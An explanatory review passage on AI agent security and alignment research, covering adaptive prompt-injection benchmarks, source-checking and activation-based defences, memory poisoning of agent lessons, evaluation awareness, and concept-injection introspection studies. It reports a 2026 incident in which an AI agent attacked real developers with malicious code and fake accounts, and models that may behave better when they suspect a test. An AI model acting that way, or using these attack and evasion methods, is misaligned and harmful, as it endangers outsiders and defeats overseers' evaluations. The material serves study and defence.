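Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. A weak defence may still stop someone who makes only a few attempts. But the near-zero attack success rates in the original studies mostly measured resistance to attacks that took no account of the defence.

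*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in agents that use websites. The researchers copied pages from ten sites and added pop-ups that looked like ordinary security checks, sign-in requests or permission requests. Each button led to one of three harmful outcomes, such as downloading a file or entering details on the attacker's page. Combining the ten sites with six pop-ups, three outcomes and two types of agent gave 360 test pages.

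The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to change the wording and appearance of the pop-up. The defences included warnings in the agent's prompt, programs that looked for suspicious content and reviewers that checked each action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm. On average, the attacker succeeded in 91.87% of cases against agents that saw only screenshots and 91.99% against those that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

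Part of the difficulty was that each button's destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that used only the screenshot couldn't check it. Genuine websites also ask people to sign in or pass security checks, so an agent that refused every such request couldn't do much ordinary work.

These results are compatible with the low rates for the newest models because the tests used different agents, environments and attackers. The figures for Opus 4.6 show that the environment alone can make a large difference. A rate of 0.41% in coding is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a convincing sign-in page.

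### Checking where a claim comes from

PIPES is designed to block false evidence before the agent reads it. Kariyappa and colleagues based it on how people read web pages. People have some idea of what each part of a page should contain, and they give an advertisement less weight than the article beside it because someone else wrote it.

The system checks a tool result in several steps:

1. It divides the result into units, such as the fields in a restaurant listing or the separate emails in an inbox.
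2. Ordinary code checks fields with a fixed format, such as numerical ratings, and treats them as trusted reference information.
3. A language model checks whether each remaining unit contains the kind of information it should.
4. The same model checks whether the unit contradicts or tries to override a more trusted source.
5. In the experiments, PIPES removed any unit that failed either check. It could instead warn the agent or ask a person.

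The false rating fails both checks because it appears in a tag, which should describe the restaurant's food, and it contradicts the rating supplied by the delivery app. PIPES removes the tag, and the agent compares the genuine ratings.

An email can be about almost anything, so for open-ended material PIPES also uses the agent's previous steps to predict what it will contain. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a website where programmers store software, PIPES predicts that the email will contain a login code and come from GitHub. It would flag an email from another sender that claimed to set a new login procedure.

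Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on two benchmarks. In VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services and travel, the attacker tried to cause a harmful variation on the agent's normal run. AgentDyn covers shopping, work on GitHub and everyday tasks, and has its own attack goals. The attacker could rewrite one part of a tool result up to ten times and could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three areas in each benchmark.

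| Defence | Gemma 4, VitaBench | Gemma 4, AgentDyn | GPT-5.6 Luna, VitaBench | GPT-5.6 Luna, AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| A model reviews each proposed action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor removes injected instructions | 19.1% | 48.3% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT removes instructions and checks actions against a plan | 17.9% | 5.0% | 14.1% | 0% |
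| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

Across all six areas, PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma and from 21.6% to 1.1% for Luna. The average success rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly for both models.

This is strong evidence that checking sources helps, but the experiment was fairly small. AgentDyn had only 20 attacks in each area, so one success changed that area's rate by five percentage points. The same Gemma model wrote the attacks and ran the defences, and a stronger attacker with more than ten attempts might do better.

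PIPES also checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A restaurant could still describe a very spicy dish as mild, and PIPES would not remove the description because it comes from the right source and contains the expected kind of information.

### How an attacker can exploit reflection

Reviewing a proposed action can fail when false evidence in the conversation makes a harmful action look like the correct response to the user's request. The reviewer in the second row of the table read the user's request, the recent conversation and the proposed action. It was good at stopping AgentDyn attacks, but on VitaBench it reduced the success rate of attacks against Luna only from 36.5% to 28.0%.

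That reviewer was separate from the agent. An agent that reviewed its own decision would start from the same false evidence, which it would already have accepted. Reconsidering which restaurant has the highest rating wouldn't help if the agent still believed the false rating. It would have to ask where the rating came from.

An agent's clear explanation of why it refused helps an honest user, but it can also show an attacker what to change. In the experiments by Kariyappa and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, attackers used feedback from the defence to improve their next attempt.

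False lessons in memory could do longer-lasting damage. Reflexion, the design by Shinn and colleagues in which an agent writes advice for its next attempt, shows how this might happen:

1. The agent reads a page on which an attacker has written a false explanation of why a task failed.
2. The explanation becomes part of the trajectory.
3. The agent reviews the trajectory and includes the explanation in its written lesson.
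4. In the next attempt, the harness presents that lesson as the agent's own advice.

By then, the lesson may no longer mention the page it came from, so checking its source would show only that the agent wrote it. Testing whether lessons improve performance might not filter it out either. Valiente and Pilly, for example, counted a lesson as good if the agent then succeeded at a task it had failed. A lesson that told the agent to visit the attacker's site before each purchase could pass this test if the purchases still went through.

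An attacker can also spread a false lesson over several harmless-looking messages. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites one such attack, MINJA, which introduces harmful reasoning gradually through ordinary-looking requests and intermediate steps.

Because the text may look normal, Xu and colleagues built a detector, AcMAS, that examines activations in groups of cooperating agents. They first recorded the activations of the model's final layer during normal runs and averaged them to obtain a typical pattern, μ. For a new response with activations h, the detector calculates

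δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where cos measures how closely the two patterns point in the same direction. If δ is above a chosen threshold, the detector treats the agent as compromised. It then moves the agent's activations part of the way back towards μ, so that the agent can keep working.

The researchers tested three families of attack on groups of 8 to 80 agents. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of compromised agents that the detector found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. When agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94, compared with 0.72 for methods that analysed the pattern of messages between agents. When agents worked at different times, the scores were 0.93 and 0.38. With the correction, attacks succeeded 3% of the time. Groups completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% when the defence isolated suspect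 agents.

These results suggest that an attack can leave traces inside a model even when its text reveals little. But AcMAS is an outside monitor, so the agents themselves didn't recognise the attacks. Attackers may also learn to evade this sort of detector. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially optimised text evaded detectors that used a model's activations to check whether it had drifted from its task.

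### Why most alarms may be false

In tests by Xu and colleagues, attackers compromised as many as 40% of the agents. Attacks on a real agent may be much rarer, in which case a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 tool results contains an attack, and an agent flags 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless results. Out of 100,000 tool results, 100 contain attacks, and the agent flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless results. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged results, about 4%, contain attacks.

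If π is the share of results that contain an attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If 40% of results contained attacks, 97% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A detector can therefore look much more useful in a test with many attacks than it would be in ordinary work.

This imaginary agent is already very good at telling attacks from harmless results, with a d′ of about 3.3, compared with roughly 2 for the agents in Kraishan's experiments on explicit error messages. Its false alarm rate would still have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%, at the same detection rate, for half its alarms to be real.

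The agent's response to an alarm therefore matters. If it abandoned the task each time, a run with 50 harmless tool results would have a 64% chance of stopping for no reason, assuming the false alarms were independent. If it asked a person each time, that person would see about 22 false alarms for each real one and might start approving everything. Removing one suspicious tag or checking a second source would disrupt the task much less.

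The agent also misses 10% of attacks. If an attacker tried seven times, and each attempt independently had that same chance of being missed, the agent would more likely than not miss at least one.

### Limits that work without detection

An agent can be safe from some attacks that it fails to recognise. For example, the agent that had to save sales figures in a folder does not need to send files to outside addresses. If its harness gives it no way to do so, an injected instruction to upload the report will fail even if the agent tries to follow it.

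Qi and colleagues describe several limits of this kind. An agent should have only the permissions and passwords its task requires. It can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect the rest of the computer. The harness can check each action before carrying it out and keep a way to undo it. Unlike a warning in the prompt, these limits still apply after an attacker has persuaded the model.

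Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now treats prompt injection like social engineering, in which fraudsters manipulate employees. The comparison is useful because a sensible company trains its staff to recognise fraud but also limits how much money one person can transfer alone. According to Lang, OpenAI also acknowledged that sophisticated prompt injection attempts succeeded about half the time before they triggered countermeasures.

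However, limits can make an agent less useful. In the AgentDyn tests, Gemma completed 96.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 81.7% with DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan, and 80.0% when a reviewer had to approve its actions. A rule also protects only against the actions it covers. The ban on early passes protected KataGo from the first adversary, but the second won by capturing stones.

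When a harmful action is clearly outside the task, such as uploading sales figures, blocking it through permissions is more dependable than asking the agent to recognise every attack. Permissions can't protect the noodle order in the same way, because the agent must be able to order food and a false rating changes only which restaurant it chooses. That order has to be protected by checking the evidence, or by having a person see the genuine ratings before confirming it.

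## Do models recognise tests, and does it change how they act?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually want to know how an agent will behave in real use, so they test it in a scenario that looks real, but the imitation is rarely perfect. For example, a customer may have no past orders, or a website may contradict a page it showed a minute earlier. An agent that notices such clues has detected an anomaly, much as it might detect a wrong tool result or an attack.

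The term covers two separate suspicions. A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, that someone is checking its conduct, or both. In a hacking competition, for example, a model knows that the organisers are measuring its skill, but it may not realise that they are also checking whether it follows the rules. The two suspicions can bias test results in opposite directions, because a model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

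### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to find out whether models recognise tests is to ask them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5), and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was meant to measure. Those models are now old, and they were judging transcripts they had been given, which is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task.

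Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it suspect a test, so researchers read the reasoning it writes while it works. The two methods can give very different results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through 100 simulated hacking challenges to test its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. That question had already revealed that there was an evaluation, so the 45% measures what the model could work out when asked.

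A model might also suspect a test without writing anything about it. To look for this, researchers can compare the activations a model produces when it reads about tests with those it produces for other text. They then find a pattern that separates the two and search for it in new runs. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of test transcripts. Such figures depend on what the pattern represents, since a model could be thinking about tests in general without believing it is in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

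Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI, whose models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. An agent that acts on this mistake may take risks with real people or systems.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of its runs. If it misbehaves at rate u when it suspects nothing and at rate k when it does, researchers will measure an overall rate of

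(1 − s)u + sk.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. For example, a model might suspect a test in 75% of runs and behave well in all of them, but misbehave in 20% of the rest. It would then misbehave in only 5% of test runs overall, but in real use, with less reason for suspicion, its rate could be close to 20%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran into this problem when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

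To find out whether suspecting a test changes how a model acts, researchers have to change the model's suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes too. Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't isn't enough, because a cautious model may both ask more questions about its situation and break fewer rules, without one causing the other.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its code more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, it went back to writing code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had found this representation in the original model, before the training, so the method didn't rely on knowing in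 advance how the behaviour would change. But the behaviour was a harmless habit they had trained into the model, and a model that has learned to behave well in tests for other reasons might respond differently.

The alternative is to make the scenario more convincing, which is getting harder. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI tested one of OpenAI's strongest models in a simulated hacking challenge. A second model played the part of the computer systems, and the researchers gave it extra turns to correct its mistakes. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

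### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI tested agents' hacking skill by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network it had built. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was normal in AISI's cyber tests at the time. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

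The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that others will install. Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and searched there for a project that the machine might be using. It found one whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code to it, and then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

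Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). Anthropic also found that the instructions had mistakenly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI accepts that this mistake contributed, but says that agents sometimes went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed.

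Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In its first report on the incident, AISI wasn't certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If Mythos 5 really believed that the developers were fictional, it mainly failed to recognise its situation, and better information should have stopped the attack.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

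Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the developers were outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people.

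They ran the model 25 times with each of nine versions of the summary, which contained from 0 to 16 clarifications. In each run, they checked whether the model continued the attack or prepared to continue it. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four of the clarifications, the model began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run.

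An explicit order had much more effect than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The database agents that Dip and colleagues tested likewise responded much more to permission to give no count than to a warning that the count was wrong. In both cases, the agents had the relevant information but did much better when also told what they could or couldn't do. Disobeying an order not to attack someone in 3 of 25 runs is still a lot, but the order was in the agent's notes, where it may have carried less weight than in the user's instructions.

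This gap between judgement and action differs from those in earlier experiments. The terminal agents that Singh and colleagues tested often recognised that their environment had changed but couldn't work out a remedy. Mythos 5 needed no special skill to stop attacking, and its answers show that it could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but it failed to apply that conclusion while working on the task.

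Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap between models' answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. So some models may say that an attack would do harm without being sure that this particular target is a real person.

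#### Why didn't the judgement carry over?

Part of the explanation may be that the models often didn't consider whether they could cause real harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that judges an attack correctly when asked may not make that judgement unprompted during a long task. The researchers suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for difficult work over many steps, but they couldn't test this because they didn't have the details of Mythos 5's training.

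They also think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions because they allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

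Mythos 5 also became more convinced as it went on that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and it gave this answer increasingly often. Another model reviewed the tool results from those runs and judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported one in a single run and were neutral in six.

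One limitation of the replays is that the maintainer in them really was simulated, so a model that saw through the simulation would have been right to say so. Mythos 5 probably didn't see through it, because it considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of these runs, and the arguments it gave would have been just as bad in a real setting. A more serious limitation is that most of the bad arguments come from answers to the researchers' questions. They may be explanations the model produced on request rather than what led it to attack, though a preliminary look at its reasoning found similar arguments there.

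### Why did newer models behave better?

To see whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the 100 simulated challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it the intended way. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
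|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

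Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its text limit before the test finished.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit it to better alignment. The reasons in the table don't help much to settle this, because a model that suspects a test might also write that an attack is out of scope.

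The uncertainty greatly affects how much we can conclude from a good score. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model behaved as it would in real use, that result would make a true rate above 1% unlikely. But if it suspected a test in 90% of the runs and would have behaved well in those regardless of what it would do in real use, only 30 runs would be informative, and they could rule out only rates above about 10%.

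Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss, even when the model says that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra usually described its tool results as fabricated, and it was right, so it might attack less often in real use. But its instructions excluded the targets it attacked, whether they were real or not. A model can also be wrong about its surroundings. In a different incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

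## Can a language model notice changes in its own internal activity?

Wrong tool results, read-only folders and poisoned web pages reach an agent as text, so a careful reader of the transcript could also notice them. But a change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, may not show up in the text. To test whether a model can detect such a change, researchers alter its activations themselves and then ask the model about the change.

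### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. (The study first appeared in 2025.) With the word "bread", it works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations in one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and average the recordings.
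3. Subtract the average from the recording for bread. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, which leaves a list of numbers that mostly represents bread. This is the concept vector.
4. Start a new conversation and tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials.
5. In the injection trials, multiply the concept vector by a chosen strength and add it to the same layer's activations while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
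6. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Ask the same question in control trials with no injection.

If a(bread) is the recording for bread, ā the average and h the activations at one token, steps 3 and 5 are

v = a(bread) − ā

h ← h + αv,

where α is the strength. The injection trials give a detection rate and the control trials a false alarm rate.

The conversation never mentions bread, so an outside reader could not infer the injected concept from it. But the injection continues while the model writes, so the model might start writing about bread and infer the answer from its own text. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept. The model also had to name the right concept and write coherently.

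### How often Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect a thought. Opus 4 did about as well, and older Claude models did worse. All of these models are now several generations old.

The model usually noticed nothing if the injection was too weak, and if it was too strong, the concept dominated its answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model claimed to see a speck of dust. Sometimes the concept affected the answer without the model noticing. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, the model denied that anything was wrong, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then remarked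 on how odd that was.

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random vectors, which represent no known concept, only when they were much stronger, and even then it reported just 9 of 100. The concept vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the apparent detections of a small Llama model.

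An agent with these rates would miss most disturbances. There were no false alarms in the 100 control trials, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, most of the agent's alarms could be false if real disturbances are rare, as with attacks.

A working agent would also get no warning that someone might tamper with its activations. When Lindsey left out this warning and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Lindsey also points out that injection is unlike anything a model encounters in training or normal use, so it is unclear how far the results apply to changes that arise naturally, such as growing confusion over a long task.

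### Telling thoughts from text

An agent that confused its own thoughts with its input might report a file or a price it had never read. To test for this, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept as the model read it. In some runs the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and in others it had to copy the sentence exactly.

Every model could report a thought, such as "bread", and still copy a sentence unrelated to it, doing both well above chance. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But the result depended on small details. For example, the Opus models did substantially worse when they weren't told to answer immediately.

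Lindsey then tested whether models recognise words they didn't choose. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey next asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

Opus 4.1 could have reached this answer just by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply. So in some trials, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply. The model then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to consult a record of what it was about to say, and someone who alters that record can mislead it.

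This ability is closer to practical use. A faulty harness or an attacker might insert a message into the agent's earlier turns, such as a false approval of a payment. If the agent recognised that it hadn't written the message, it could object before acting on it. This check probably wouldn't catch a false lesson in a memory like Reflexion's, because the agent reads the lesson in a new prompt, without the text that led up to it.

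### A default "no" and what overrides it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the process behind these reports in open models, whose activations anyone can examine. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. At their usual injection strength, the model detected about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms. The detection rate varied greatly between concepts, with 97% for "trees" and zero for "monuments".

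They broke the model's later layers down into features, which are small patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one kind of thing. Two groups turned out to matter:

- **Gates** are features in later layers that push the answer towards "no". They are most active when nothing has disturbed the model.
- **Evidence carriers** are features in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates.

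When Macar and colleagues injected the concept "bread", both food-related features and more general ones fed into the evidence carriers. The carriers suppressed the gates, which removed the default "no" and allowed the model to report a thought. With a concept such as "monuments", the gates stayed more active and the model answered "no" as usual.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they left the injection in place but reset up to 200 gates to their undisturbed values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from disturbed runs into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Its answer depends heavily on the gates, so anything else that suppressed them could presumably cause a false alarm.

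The evidence carriers are harder to characterize because they number in the hundreds of thousands. Switching off a small group had little effect on detection, but switching off all those connected to the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity.

Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the model. To measure naming separately from detection, Macar and colleagues began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept. Setting the gates back to normal lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. An agent with this mechanism could know that something was wrong inside it without knowing what, much as agents in a changed environment often notice a problem but can't find the cause.

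### Where the ability comes from

The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, couldn't tell when a thought had been injected. It claimed to detect one in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials. Lindsey had found the same failure in early versions of Claude models.

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, to see when the ability appears. The version trained on example answers still gave many false alarms. These fell to nearly zero after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two replies to the same prompt people or another model preferred.

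Macar and colleagues repeated this stage under controlled conditions, using 5,000 pairs of replies. After ordinary preference training, the detection rate was 14.4 points above the false alarm rate. After training on the preferred replies alone, it was 13.5 points below, so comparing good replies with bad ones seems to matter. The subject of the replies didn't matter, since training on any one topic produced the ability to some extent and leaving out any one topic didn't remove it. It is not obvious why learning to prefer better answers should make a model better at noticing injected concepts.

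A base model may still have the information and fail only at the yes-or-no question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a related base model, OLMo 3 32B, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked which one. With a strong disturbance in the first layer, the model chose correctly in 89.6% of trials, compared with 11.1% for guessing. With the same relative strength at layer 6, it chose correctly in 37.7%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that three models could locate an injected concept among ten positions more often than chance.

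Rubin and colleagues trained a simple outside program to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Very early in the model's training, the program was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. An engineer who wants to know whether something has disturbed an agent may therefore learn more from an outside monitor, such as the AcMAS detector for compromised agents, than from asking the agent.

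### Signals that don't reach the answer

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and many assistants also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training kept models from reporting some detections. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, so they removed that direction from Gemma. At a lower injection strength than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

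The altered model may only have become more inclined to say "yes", without getting better at detecting changes. Its d′, a measure of detection ability that accounts for this inclination, was about 1.81. The original model's d′ is uncertain because that model raised no false alarms. If its true false alarm rate was 0.1%, for example, its d′ was already about 1.85. Removing the refusal direction also makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, so few people would want to do this to a working agent.

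Macar and colleagues got a better result by training a single list of numbers and adding it to the model's activations in every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. They think the addition mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects, since the process behind the reports changed little.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) found a hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model for writing code. They fixed the text of the first exchange in a conversation, injected a concept only during that exchange, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Neither the model's own words nor an ongoing injection could therefore reveal the concept, so the model had to use what remained in its stored activations from the earlier text.

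With a plain question, injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model can access its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of a "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. If these probabilities are treated as detection and false alarm rates, d′, which measures how well the answers distinguish the two cases, rose from about 0.13 to 2.15. The document therefore did more than make the model more likely to say "yes".

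Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some of the signal had already been present. They used the logit lens, which shows what answer the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, "yes" became more likely from around layer 48, peaked near layer 60, and then dropped sharply in the last few of the model's 64 layers. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they didn't test this.

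In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

Wording that raises one model's accuracy can lower another's. The explanatory document raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, counting injection and control trials equally, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75% to 38%. The Qwen model's accuracy was 68% to 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether any concept seemed especially prominent. The model could perhaps answer that question by naming the most prominent concept, without detecting the injection.

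If an agent says its internal activity hasn't changed, that is weak evidence that it hasn't. A harness with access to the model's intermediate layers could check them directly. A harness that can only prompt the model might get a different answer from a different prompt.

### Training models to report injections

A general prompt can bring out some of this ability, but direct training works better. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to say whether a concept had been injected and to identify it. The training examples included injected concepts, misleading hints about the concept, random disturbances and trials with no disturbance. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

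| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in detection rate, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 85.5% of injections and a DeepSeek model of the same size detected 50%.

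The trained ability was narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of concept vectors calculated in the same way as its training vectors. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated the vectors in other ways, Gemma detected them well only if they pointed in a similar direction. It detected just 1% of the vectors produced by one common method. The model had learned to recognise a certain kind of injection and would probably miss many other internal changes. It also ignored nearly all random disturbances, but it had been trained to.

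Training also damaged other skills. Gemma's score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the training's effect on the model by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection, but that was still far below the original. The Qwen models lost less.

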